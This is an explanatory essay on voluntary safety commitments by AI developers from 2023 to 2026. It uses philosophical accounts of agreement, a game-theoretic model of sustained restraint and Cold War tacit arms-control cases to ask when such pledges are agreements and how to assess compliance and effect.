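# Voluntary commitments by AI developers: whether they are agreements and how to assess them

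## The pledges AI developers have made and the terms used to judge them

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a stated promise that the law did not require. AI developers have made many of them since 2023, including promises to test models for dangerous abilities before release, guard them against theft and let outsiders inspect them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe much of global AI policy as centred on voluntary action by large companies. They say voluntary measures let companies try different ways of reaching a goal and can work across countries with different legal systems. They also warn that, because these measures carry no penalty, a company can sign and then do only part of what it promised, or do it in a way that outsiders cannot check.

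Events in September 2026 showed how hard such promises are to classify. On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that AI companies should improve their models more slowly because safety work was falling behind. Three rivals publicly agreed that weekend. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that his company would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed too, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* On 18 September paying subscribers to the four companies' chatbots sued the companies, alleging that the public statements amounted to an unlawful pact to slow down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

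Eleven days later, the same four companies, which were accused of having an unwritten agreement, signed a one-page document at the White House with Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. In this Accord they promised internal controls and outside audits of their models. President Trump, who also signed, called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). It is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

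### Four kinds of pledge

AI pledges differ in who gives them and who receives them, and on that basis they fall into four kinds.

A company can write and revise its own policy without any other company's consent. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* mentions it as an early outline of the standards Amodei wants rivals to share.

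In a joint pledge, several companies put their names to one text. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Samsung Electronics and China's Zhipu.ai, did so at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks before the next summit, in France. The text, preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also includes a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if the companies cannot keep the risks below thresholds they have set.

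A pledge to a government has a definite recipient. For example, in July 2023 seven American companies made commitments to the Biden administration that were meant to make their products safe before release.

Matching public statements are the loosest kind of pledge. The replies to Amodei on 12 September had no common text or signatures, and the executives did not all endorse the same thing. Altman took up a specific proposal, outside evaluators, while Musk backed the argument without naming any policy.

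A document can belong to more than one kind. The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments, but only the companies undertake anything in them. The Accord is a joint pledge by title ("Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities"), but it also has a president's signature.

### The main pledges, July 2023 to December 2026

- July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024.
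- May 2024: Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments.
- 2024: Companies made a separate set of commitments to the White House on combating image-based sexual abuse.
- August 2026: Leading developers accepted a voluntary framework for government review of certain models, reportedly for up to 30 days before release. The administration does not plan to publish it, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.
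- 12–13 September 2026: Heads of rival companies publicly supported Amodei's call for a slower pace.
- 29 September 2026: Six companies and President Trump signed the Accord.
- 9 November 2026: Governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris. The developers among them committed to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting models down. The text and signatories are in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).
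- 16 November 2026: Turkey launched a pledge on AI's environmental impact at the COP31 climate talks. Alibaba was the only big technology company to have signed by the following day, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026).
- 3 December 2026: The Accord's signatories and the White House set dates for carrying it out.
- 4 December 2026: The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, published the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting of AI leaders convened by King Charles.

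Membership varies a good deal between pledges. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Accord and the Paris declaration. Google and Meta signed the Accord in Washington but not the Paris declaration. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting without signing, but the company later signed the Paris declaration.

Sources can disagree even about who signed a pledge. The Dutch government lists nine companies under the Paris text, while Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts ten by including Sakana AI. For the Dumfries principles, LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, relies on the BBC in calling Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. But the Ditchley Foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), describes people from those companies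 as participants who contributed, and has no list of signatories. It quotes an OpenAI executive as saying that the company welcomes the principles, which is weaker than a promise to follow them. Unless signatures or an equivalent statement from the companies emerge, it is safer to say only that they took part.

### Terms that come apart

People often use "pledge", "agreement" and "binding" as if each implied the others. Six terms need separate meanings.

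A *pledge* is an undertaking to do or refrain from something. Many sentences in signed documents are not pledges. In the Paris text, developers "commit" to disclose the limitations of their models, which is a pledge. They also "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards, which is not a pledge because it doesn't oblige them to do anything in particular.

An *agreement* is an arrangement between two or more parties, based on their mutual consent to the same content. One party can make a pledge alone. An agreement does not have to be in writing. Philosophers and courts use different tests to decide when consent is mutual.

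A pledge or agreement is *binding* when it creates a duty, which may be legal, moral or political. "Non-binding" usually means only that the parties intended no legal duty, so a document can be morally binding but legally unenforceable. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "binding" alone which kind of duty is meant. For example, LaCasse, following the news outlet Semafor, reported in December that the Accord's signatories had accepted "binding deadlines", and added that nobody knew what would happen to a company that missed them. Some of the wording in the White House's own statement, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, is softer. It says each company "will aim to" have a board committee meet by 31 January 2027.

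*Enforcement* is action taken to make someone keep a commitment or to penalise them for breaking it. A binding agreement can go unenforced. If a borrower never repays a loan made under a signed contract and the lender decides not to sue, the contract is still binding. Customers can also penalise a company for breaking a promise that has no legal force, by taking their business elsewhere. The 2023 White House commitments provided for little enforcement of either kind. Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

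*Compliance* is conduct that matches what the pledge says, whatever the reason for it. It requires neither an agreement nor enforcement, so a developer that promises on its own to publish safety tests with each new model, and does so every time, has complied fully. A unilateral promise can also be more exact than a collective one. Amazon declined to comment on the COP31 pledge but pointed to its own target of cutting the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65 percent from 2019 to 2030, which an outsider with the right data could check. Compliance is also distinct from evidence of compliance. When Wang and colleagues scored companies on the 2023 commitments, a zero meant that they had found no sufficient public document, and they accept that a company might have kept its word without publishing proof.

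*Effect* is the difference between what a signatory did and what it would have done without the pledge. News coverage confuses this term with compliance more often than any other. Rugaber and colleagues observed that companies were already taking some of the Accord's steps in some form, or had previously promised to. A company that already employed an outside auditor when it signed would immediately comply with that part of the text, but the pledge would have had no effect there. A company that promises four audits a year and carries out two has broken its promise, but the promise still had an effect if the company would otherwise have carried out none.

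### Why the classification matters

Sorting a pledge into the right kind settles, or at least narrows, three practical matters.

Who may complain of a breach depends on who received the pledge. If a company departs from its own policy, anyone can criticise it, but it has not broken a promise to another party. If the company made the pledge to a government, that government has a standing to complain that the general public lacks. It may choose not to use it, however, and the people in office change. The US government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that the commitments companies had made to his administration were never undone. In a joint pledge, the other signatories may be able to complain if they made their promises to one another, but they may instead have each made similar promises to the public.

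That distinction also determines whether one party's breach releases the others. If two developers each agree to pause training on condition that the other does, and one resumes, the other has a good argument that its own duty has lapsed. If each had instead promised the public an unconditional pause, the rival's conduct would be no excuse. The Seoul text has no clause that makes one company's duties depend on another's performance, so a signatory that published no framework did not release the other fifteen from publishing theirs. The Accord looks similar, since the wording in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* makes "every company" responsible for its own technology. Coordinated slowing is different because a company that slows alone may fall behind its rivals, so its willingness to continue will probably depend on what they do.

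American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. A company that slows its own work for its own reasons has not made an agreement, even if its rivals do the same. The subscribers' lawsuit therefore depends on whether the September statements were an agreement or parallel conduct, in which companies act alike but independently. Amodei had anticipated this problem and asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Mutual consent would make a slowdown more dependable, since each company could hold the others to it, but it is also what the plaintiffs have to prove.

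### The order of the assessment

Anyone judging a pledge can work through five questions. The order matters because most of the answers rely on earlier ones.

1. Is there an agreement, and between whom? The answer fixes the parties and the content. A "no" does not end the inquiry, since a promise made alone can still be kept or broken.
2. What is the pledge for? Signatories may differ on this. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. A first step towards legislation and a substitute for legislation deserve different yardsticks.
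3. What form does it take? This covers how precise the wording is, what deadlines it sets, who checks performance and what follows a failure. The August 2026 framework stops an outside assessor here, because the public cannot read it.
4. Did the signatories keep it? Wang and colleagues had to break the eight White House commitments into 30 narrower indicators before they could answer, because the original wording gave no test for when a company had done enough.
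5. Did it change anything? A record of compliance cannot answer this without some account of what the companies would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report, perhaps six months after signing, what they did on each commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell whether the pledge altered their conduct.

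## What makes an understanding an agreement

The first step in judging a pledge is to decide whether there is an agreement and between whom, and philosophers disagree on how to decide this. Most have treated an agreement as an exchange of promises. Some treat it as a joint decision, and others hold that people can keep to a common pattern of behaviour without promising anything. The accounts differ on who can complain of a breach and whether one party's breach frees the others.

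A single example can test them. Two AI developers, Alder and Birch, have each trained a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Each keeps its model off the market for a year. This could come about in five ways:

- (a) *Coincidence.* Neither developer knows that the other has such a model.
- (b) *Private awareness.* Each finds out that the other is holding back, but they never discuss it.
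- (c) *An unanswered offer.* Alder writes to Birch, "We will hold ours back if you hold back yours." Birch does not reply, and does not release.
- (d) *A signed text.* Both sign a page on which each undertakes to the other to hold back its model.
- (e) *Separate promises.* Each promises the same government, at its own meeting with officials, to hold back its model.

An outsider who watched only the market would see the same thing in every case.

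### Common knowledge

Several of the accounts rely on the technical term *common knowledge*, which the philosopher Margaret Gilbert credits to David Lewis. In *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation* (1993), she writes that something is common knowledge between two people when it is, roughly, "out in the open" between them. The usual definition is that each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

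Two people can both know something without it being common knowledge. Suppose, as in case (b), that Alder's chief executive hears from a former Birch engineer that Birch is holding back its model, while Birch's chief executive hears the same about Alder from an investor. Alder's chief executive doesn't know that Birch's chief executive has heard about Alder, so she cannot read Birch's restraint as a response to her own. If both executives then announce their decisions from the same conference stage, each sees the other listening, and the restraint becomes common knowledge.

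Common knowledge alone does not make an agreement. Everyone on a railway platform may know that everyone else is waiting for the same train, but they have not agreed to anything. Common knowledge still matters because two people can hardly consent to something together if one of them does not know that the other is consenting.

### Agreement as an exchange of promises

On the standard view, an agreement is an exchange of promises. It needs at least two parties, and each must promise the other something, either in words or by an act that both understand as a promise. The promised acts can differ, as when one party delivers goods and the other pays for them. Each party then has a duty to the other, who can complain of a breach or waive the duty. The signed text in case (d) fits this view easily.

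Gilbert rejects the view that an agreement is a pair of promises. In her example, Mike suggests to Jane that he walk Fido, the dog, at three and that she feed him at five. Jane says, "That's fine." If these words were a pair of promises, Mike's duty would begin when he spoke, before Jane had any duty. And if Mike never walked Fido, Jane's promise would still bind her, since only she can break it. (Fido's need for food would still be a reason to feed him, but that reason doesn't depend on an agreement.) Gilbert argues that in an ordinary agreement the duties begin at the same time and depend on each other.

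She considers two ways to fix this by making the promises conditional. In the first, Alder might say, "If you promise to hold back, I promise to hold back," and Birch might then promise. Their duties can now begin together, but they are separate from then on, so if Birch later releases its model, Alder's promise still stands. In the second, each might promise to hold back *if the other does*. This frees each party when the other fails to hold back, but neither has promised to do anything unless the other holds back, so both could release their models tomorrow without breaking their word. Similarly, when companies say they would slow down if their rivals did, all of them can be sincere without any of them slowing down.

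The philosopher Kent Bach defended the standard view, replying that Gilbert's examples are exchanges only in a thin sense, and that promises which the parties exchange in a fuller sense can make up an agreement. His reply has some merit. If Alder gives its promise in return for Birch's, as a buyer gives money in return for goods, then Birch's failure plausibly deprives Alder of what it was promised in return. *Agreement as Joint Promise* (2011) also explains agreements in terms of promises, and finds the link between the promises in the parties' motives. Each believes that she will promise if and only if the other does, this belief moves her to promise, and each is aware of it. This explains well why the parties promise together, but explains less well why a breach months later should end the other party's duty.

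Oliver Black, a philosopher and practising solicitor, analyses agreements as offer and acceptance, without using promises. Case (c) then depends on whether Birch accepted. If Birch had released its model the next day, Alder would have known that the offer had failed. But Birch may have held the model back because it accepted, because its own safety team objected, or because the model wasn't ready. Courts have their own tests for acceptance by conduct.

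### Agreement as a joint commitment

Gilbert proposes that an agreement is in effect a *joint decision*. Someone who decides by herself to eat in the factory cafeteria can drop the plan whenever she likes, but when two people decide something together, neither can drop it alone. Gilbert compares this to a lock that opens only when every party turns their own key.

Her conditions are fairly easy to meet. Each party must intentionally express to the other a willingness to accept jointly that one will do X and the other will do Y, and it must be common knowledge between them that both have done so. They need no special wording or existing institution of agreeing. The result is a *joint commitment*, which has three features that a pair of separate promises lacks. It begins for everyone at once, when the last party has expressed willingness; only the parties together can cancel it; and if one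 party breaks it, it ends for all. Until a party breaks it or they cancel it together, it applies in full, so on this account Alder could not release its model merely because it suspected Birch of planning to release its own.

It may sometimes be right to break such a commitment, as in Gilbert's example of missing a party to save a life. But the duty remains as long as the agreement stands, even if something more important comes up. If a pandemic began and Alder's model could speed up work on a vaccine, Alder might be justified in releasing it, but it would still be breaking its agreement with Birch.

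Gilbert also thinks that an agreement made under pressure is still an agreement. She contrasts two cases in which a woman called Betty signs a contract to pay for a house she does not want. In the first, a trickster covers up the contract so that Betty thinks she is giving him her autograph, and she has not agreed to anything. In the second, a man holds a gun to her head and she decides to sign. Gilbert holds that Betty has then agreed, unwillingly, and has a duty of agreement, though it may be reasonable for her to break it. Most philosophers who have written on the subject deny this. On Gilbert's view, a developer that signed a text under pressure from a president could not later use that pressure to deny that it had agreed.

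Gilbert's account runs into difficulty with large groups. If sixteen companies had a joint commitment and one of them broke it, the other fifteen would all be free of it, so the least reliable member could dissolve the whole arrangement. People who draft agreements among many parties often want the agreement to survive a breach by one of them. Gilbert's claims are about typical everyday agreements, and she leaves open whether arrangements with a different structure also count as agreements. A multi-company pledge that survives one member's breach could therefore still be an agreement, though not one built on her model.

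It can also be hard to tell whether a company's restraint expresses willingness. In Gilbert's analysis, "Shall we dance?" expresses willingness that takes effect if the other person answers suitably, and presumably taking the offered hand is a suitable answer. Holding back a model is much harder to interpret because it looks exactly like doing nothing. On her account, case (c) is an agreement only if Birch's restraint expressed willingness and both companies openly understood it that way.

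### Duties that come from raising expectations

A promise can be binding even if the other party offers nothing in return. In *Promising*, T. M. Scanlon (1998) distinguishes two explanations of why people must keep promises. The first is that promising is a useful or fair social practice whose rules people have a duty to follow. The second is that breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints.

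Scanlon himself defends the expectation view, through what he calls Principle F. It applies when one person deliberately leads another to expect some act, knows that the other wants to be assured of it, and succeeds in assuring them, and both understand what is going on. The first person must then do the act unless the other consents to its omission or there is some special justification. The course notes in Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023) explain that Principle F, unlike other principles in Scanlon's account, does not let people off for giving timely warning that they have changed their minds. The notes retell his case of the guilty secret, in which a man asks you to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. He would have done nothing differently without your promise, so you cannot have misled him into a choice that left him worse off. But he wanted the assurance,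 and you still owe him your silence. A government in case (e) may likewise have made no plans based on Alder's promise, and Alder would still wrong it by releasing the model.

This account does not require an established practice of promising. Liberman (2020) recounts Scanlon's example of two strangers from different societies on opposite banks of a river. Each stranger's hunting weapon has landed on the other's side, and they manage to promise to return the weapons. The account also does not require both parties to promise. In case (c), Alder has deliberately assured Birch that it will hold back if Birch does, so once Birch holds back, Alder has a duty to Birch. Birch has a matching duty only if it meant its silence to reassure Alder and Alder took it that way.

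Critics raise two objections. The first is that the account is circular. The listener is supposed to expect the act because the speaker promised it, but a promise seems to be a good reason to expect the act only if it already creates a duty, which is what the account was meant to explain. The second concerns promises that nobody believes. Suppose Alder has broken its last four safety pledges and makes a fifth, which every official in the room privately disbelieves. The pledge has assured no one, so it is hard to see how Principle F could apply. Yet it would be odd if a company could free itself from future promises by becoming notorious for breaking them. This is a serious defect in a principle for judging pledges, and a sensible assessor will hold a company to its pledges whether or not anyone believed them.

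### Conventions, which need no promise

In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that promises depend on conventions, reversing the usual order of explanation. Before people have a convention of using certain words to commit themselves, a promise is, in his words, "naturally something altogether unintelligible". Conventions must therefore be able to arise without promises. His best-known example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), is of two men in a rowing boat who have to pull together to get anywhere, and do so without discussing it.

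Hume thought that rules of property arise in a similar way. Each person sees that everyone gains if all respect possessions, tells the others so, and resolves to do his part "on condition that others will do the same". Hume thought this was enough to make whoever had the first opportunity go ahead. Gilbert's point about conditional promises casts some doubt on this, since the one who goes first needs a reason to believe that the others will follow. A developer that holds back a model may wait months to learn what its rival has done, whereas rowers find out within a stroke.

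Hume calls the result "a kind of convention or agreement", so his "agreement" is broader than the everyday one. Locke's notion of tacit agreement lies somewhere between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it as a situation in which nobody has explicitly agreed but matters are otherwise as if they had, and adds that the main challenge is to say in exactly what respects. Alder and Birch could dispute those respects in case (c).

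David Lewis gave Hume's idea a precise form in *Convention* (1969), and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as arguably still the received view in philosophy. Lewis defines a convention as a regularity in behaviour that solves a *coordination problem*, a situation in which people want to match one another and could do so in more than one way. For example, some groups greet each other with a handshake and some with a bow. Roughly, Lewis requires that people follow the pattern, expect each other to follow it, and each prefer to follow it provided the others do, and that all of this is common knowledge. A stranger who bows where others shake hands may cause confusion, but he has not broken his word to anybody. Gilbert again disagrees in *Joint Commitment*, arguing that conventions, like agreements, have a joint commitment at their core, which would give the others standing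 to complain.

Whether restraint between developers can be a convention in Lewis's sense depends on what each would gain by releasing alone. Suppose a developer values a year in which both hold back at 3, a year in which both release at 2, and a year of holding back alone at 0. If a developer that releases alone takes all the public blame and ends up with 1, each does best by matching the other, and mutual restraint can become a stable convention. If releasing alone instead captures the market and is worth 4, each does better by releasing whatever the other does, getting 4 rather than 3 if the other holds back and 2 rather than 0 if it releases. Both then release and get 2, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. This second case is not a coordination problem, so Lewis's account does not cover it.

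Hume's account is less strict, because he accepts that a single just act can leave the person who performs it worse off, as long as the whole scheme benefits everyone. Repeated dealings, in which each side can respond to the other's breach, may then sustain the scheme. But on either account a convention requires more than one year without incident, so cases (a) and (b) could at most be the beginning of one.

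### The five cases compared

The accounts of agreement have more in common than their differences suggest. They differ mainly on whether an unanswered offer counts as an agreement, and on what follows when a party breaches a signed text.

| How the restraint came about | Accounts that find an agreement between the developers | Whom a breach wrongs | Does one breach free the other developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
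| (a) Coincidence | None | Neither developer | Neither had a duty to the other |
| (b) Private awareness | None, though a convention could grow if the restraint recurs and comes into the open | Neither developer | Neither had a duty, but each may lose its reason to hold back |
| (c) Unanswered offer | Joint commitment and offer-and-acceptance, if Birch's restraint openly expressed consent; exchange of promises, if it also counted as a promise | Birch, if Alder releases first; Alder, only if Birch consented or deliberately reassured it | Alder is free if Birch releases; if Alder releases first, Birch is free under joint commitment, and had no duty if it never consented |
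| (d) Signed text | Exchange of promises, joint commitment, offer-and-acceptance | The other developer | Yes under joint commitment; under a simple exchange of promises, only if the duties are conditional |
| (e) Separate promises | None | The government | No, unless the promise was conditional on the rival's conduct |

The entries for the signed text assume that the two companies make their promises to each other. If each company promises only the public that it will hold back, having both signatures on one page adds very little, and the case is closer to (e).

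### Several promises to one government

Case (e) is the easiest to misjudge because it can look much like a joint agreement. It is like two people borrowing from the same bank on the same day, using the same printed form. If one stops paying, only the bank can complain, and the other borrower still has to repay her own loan.

Two developers' promises to the government also don't become an agreement between them just because each knows about the other's. Suppose the government brings Alder and Birch together for a ceremony, and each watches the other sign an identical sheet addressed to the government. Their promises are common knowledge, but neither developer has expressed willingness to the other. Even if Birch counted on Alder's promise when it made its own plans, and would be disappointed if Alder broke it, Principle F gives Birch no claim because Alder set out to assure the government.

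The matching White House commitments of July 2023 therefore do not by themselves show that the seven companies had agreed anything with one another. An assessor would need further evidence. The companies might have settled among themselves what each would offer before they met officials. Each might have told the government, with the others' knowledge, that its promise held only while the rest kept theirs. Or officials might have passed assurances between the companies. Competition law has its own test for such arrangements. In a published text, the most useful signs of an agreement are wording that makes one company's duty depend on another's conduct and a clause on what happens when a signatory withdraws.

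### Agreements without enforcement

Thomas Hobbes gave the most famous argument for doubting that an unenforceable agreement is an agreement. He reasoned that without a power over both parties, whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, and so takes a risk for nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts his approach with Locke's. Locke took the duty to honour agreements as given and used it to explain political duties, whereas Hobbes tried to derive that duty from the social contract itself.

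An agreement does not have to be enforceable, though Hobbes's worry is a good reason to be careful about acting first. No court will hear Jane's complaint about Fido's walk, yet she and Mike plainly had an agreement. In a purer case from Gilbert, two friends agree that when one leaves the room she will say "Bip" and the other will say "Bop". They have agreed even though neither cares whether it happens or will do anything differently because of it. Enforcement also presupposes a duty that exists before the penalty does. If unenforceable agreements did not exist, the complaint that companies break them with impunity would make no sense.

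A promise does not need even an informal sanction, such as a damaged reputation. On Hume's account, people who use the words of a promise accept a penalty if they fail, chiefly that others will stop trusting them. This penalty supports the practice of promising, but it need not apply to every promise. Liberman describes a traveller who talks the people of a remote town out of their cash, promises to pay them back and disappears. He has broken his promise even though he will never face a penalty for it.

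The claim comes closest to the truth for conventions, which consist partly of what people expect of each other. If Alder and Birch had only a pattern of mutual restraint, and each stopped believing that the other would keep to it, the convention would soon end. But if two companies have signed a text, they still have an agreement even when they no longer trust each other and no one can enforce it, and either of them can still break it.

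## Recognising an unwritten agreement: restraint in arms control

When Alder offers to hold back its model and Birch holds back too without replying, an outsider cannot easily tell whether they have an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same difficulty at times when each limited its nuclear weapons without a treaty in force. Each had to judge whether the other was responding or only doing what suited it anyway. Historians now know much of what both governments said and did, so these cases are a useful test of how to recognise an unwritten agreement.

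### How rivals arrange restraint without a text

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that rivals usually share some interests, even in war, and can bargain over them without talking. He and Morton Halperin applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) credits them with the classic Cold War case for arms control, which relied on less formal measures as well as binding agreements. The measures Schelling and Halperin described range in formality from a detailed treaty to self-restraint that each side consciously makes conditional on the other's behaviour.

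Rivals reach the informal end of that scale through *tacit bargaining*. A project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, defines this as an attempt to influence another state's choices through one's own behaviour instead of through diplomatic exchanges. It differs from coercion because the result depends on both sides acting voluntarily. It usually has four parts:

1. One side holds back in a way the other can see.
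2. The other side does something that the first can recognise as a response.
3. Both can identify the limit they are keeping to.
4. Each makes it clear that it will resume if the other does.

The limit has to be simple, because the two sides never get to discuss its details. Schelling's example, excerpted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, is poison gas in the Second World War. A rule allowing some gas would have left each side guessing what the other would accept about how much, where and against whom, while "no gas" raised none of these questions. The European powers had all signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned gas. Schelling thought the protocol only gave them an agreement they could keep if they chose to, knowing the enemy would retaliate if they didn't, and did not itself explain their restraint.

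The law can punish a breach as a crime, require the offender to pay for the damage, or release the other side from its own duty. Most international agreements provide for release, which is also almost the only remedy under a tacit agreement. A written agreement can still make the limit clearer and a breach harder to deny.

Tacit bargaining can fail even when both sides want it to succeed. Downs, Rocke and Siverson, in *Arms Races and Cooperation* (1985), compared it with unilateral action and negotiation as ways of slowing an arms race, and listed four sources of uncertainty. A rival may misrepresent what it is doing. Intelligence agencies may miss what it has done. Observers may see an act but misread the reason for it. Leaders may not fully control their own forces, so a general's decision can be mistaken for the government's. The publisher of Downs and Rocke's later book, *Tacit Bargaining,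 Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990), describes tacit bargaining as a third path besides war and negotiation, and as especially relevant to maintaining treaties.

### When restraint can last

Game theory gives a condition under which restraint can survive without a court or police force. Suppose two rivals choose, round after round, whether to hold back or cheat. In each round a side gets R if both hold back, P if neither does, and T if it cheats while the other holds back, where T > R > P. Let *d*, between 0 and 1, be the weight a side gives to the next round compared with the present one. *d* is higher if the side is patient and expects the contest to continue.

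Suppose also that cheating goes undetected for *k* rounds, after which the other side stops holding back for good. A side that always holds back gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1−*d*) in total. A cheat gets T for *k* rounds and P from then on, which is worth (T(1−*d*ᵏ) + P*d*ᵏ)/(1−*d*). Holding back is at least as good as cheating if

*d*ᵏ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With T=5, R=3 and P=1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If the other side notices cheating after one round, *d* must be at least 0.5. If it takes three rounds, *d* must be at least about 0.79, because 0.79 cubed is roughly 0.5. The threshold rises because the cheat keeps its advantage for longer before the other side responds, not because either side has become greedier or less trustworthy.

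A side can therefore make restraint easier to sustain by letting its rival see what it is doing, even if it promises nothing new. For Alder and Birch, the condition also gives a threshold of 0.5 where releasing alone captures the market (T=4, R=3, P=2), so the two could hold back year after year if each noticed a release within a year and gave next year at least half the weight of this one.

Meeting the condition makes lasting restraint possible, but does not guarantee it. If both sides know which round is the last, each will cheat in it, which removes the reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the start. A false alarm can also end mutual restraint. The formula leaves out what the honest side loses while the cheat goes undetected, which may be enough to stop it from being the first to hold back. Fearon argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*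 (1998) that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce, but also gives each side a reason to hold out for better terms, since it will have to live with them for longer.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. Both countries kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in September. In August, President Eisenhower had offered to stop American tests for a year from the start of test-ban talks on 31 October, unless the Soviet Union tested after that date. Britain made a similar offer.

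The Soviet Union tested twice in the first days of November. Eisenhower replied that these tests freed the United States from its offer, but that it would hold off testing for now. All three countries then stopped. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing and promised to give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that his country would not test unless the Western powers did.

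The restraint ended on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union began a series of more than 50 tests days after announcing that it would resume. It blamed international tension, which was high over Berlin, and the tests France had carried out since February 1960. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later. President Kennedy said the following March that the country would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

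The American and Soviet governments had at least an informal understanding in 1959. It was weaker in 1960 and 1961, after Eisenhower had said that the United States was free to test. Eisenhower treated the November tests as releasing him from something, and Khrushchev made his restraint conditional on the West's. Self-interest doesn't explain either of these, though it explains the dates quite well. All three governments had hurried through tests before the deadline and had results to study, and fallout was alarming the public. The Soviet Union started again when it had large new weapons to try out.

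Other countries could quickly detect a large explosion but not the months of preparation before it, so the Soviet Union got a head start. It was also unclear what counted as a test. During the moratorium, American scientists secretly ran experiments that released less nuclear energy than a pound of explosive, and the government did not regard them as tests.

### The SALT limits without a treaty in force, 1977–1986

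The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced an Interim Agreement in 1972 that froze the number of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers for five years. Shortly before it expired in October 1977, each government stated separately that it would do nothing inconsistent with the agreement while talks continued, provided that the other showed similar restraint. The two governments signed a successor, SALT II, in 1979, but the United States never ratified it. Ronald Reagan criticised SALT II in his election campaign, but as president he said in 1982 that he would not undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint.

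SALT II never came into force, but for several years both sides gave things up to stay within its limits. In 1985, as a new American missile submarine was about to begin sea trials, Reagan had an older one dismantled to keep the total down. The two governments also argued about compliance. Reagan's administration repeatedly complained that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty, for example by testing a second new type of land-based missile when the treaty allowed only one. The Soviet Union replied that the missile was a permitted modernisation of an old type.

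In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer comply with SALT II, and in November it exceeded the treaty's limit on bombers, according to Carnegie Moscow Center (2019). The Soviet Union said that it would keep to the limits for the time being. Kartchner and Pitman (2002), in *Alternative Approaches to Arms Control in a Changing World*, write that both sides kept to the 1972 agreement until a new treaty replaced it in 1991. This may be consistent with the events of 1986, because the 1972 agreement covered missile launchers and not bombers. But Reagan had said that SALT would no longer set the standard for American forces, so if the United States stayed within SALT's limits after that, it was not doing so to keep an understanding.

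The 1986 announcement partly supports the sceptics. Reagan said that the United States would dismantle two more old submarines, but he gave cost and military usefulness as the reasons, whereas a year earlier dismantling a submarine had been a way of keeping to the limits. Sceptics conclude that the limits had never demanded much, and that the United States dropped them once they stood in the way of a programme it cared about. They may be right that the restraint was shallow, but this does not show that there was no understanding, since Reagan justified leaving it by accusing the Soviet Union of violations.

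### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991–1992

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He called on the Soviet Union to take similar steps. Mikhail Gorbachev responded on 5 October with measures covering many of the same types of weapon. Bush and Boris Yeltsin, president of the new Russian state, announced further cuts within a day of each other in January 1992.

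Kartchner and Pitman describe the first announcements as simultaneous, but Gorbachev's came eight days after Bush's. That gave him time to respond to Bush's list, and the overlap between the two lists suggests that he did. Neither president asked for equal numbers, and *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia* (Kühn and Williams, 2024) describes the cuts as unilateral and asymmetric. Stanford's Center for International Security and Arms Control (1998) studied this method in 1990 and 1991 as a faster substitute for treaties, calling it "reciprocal unilateral measures".

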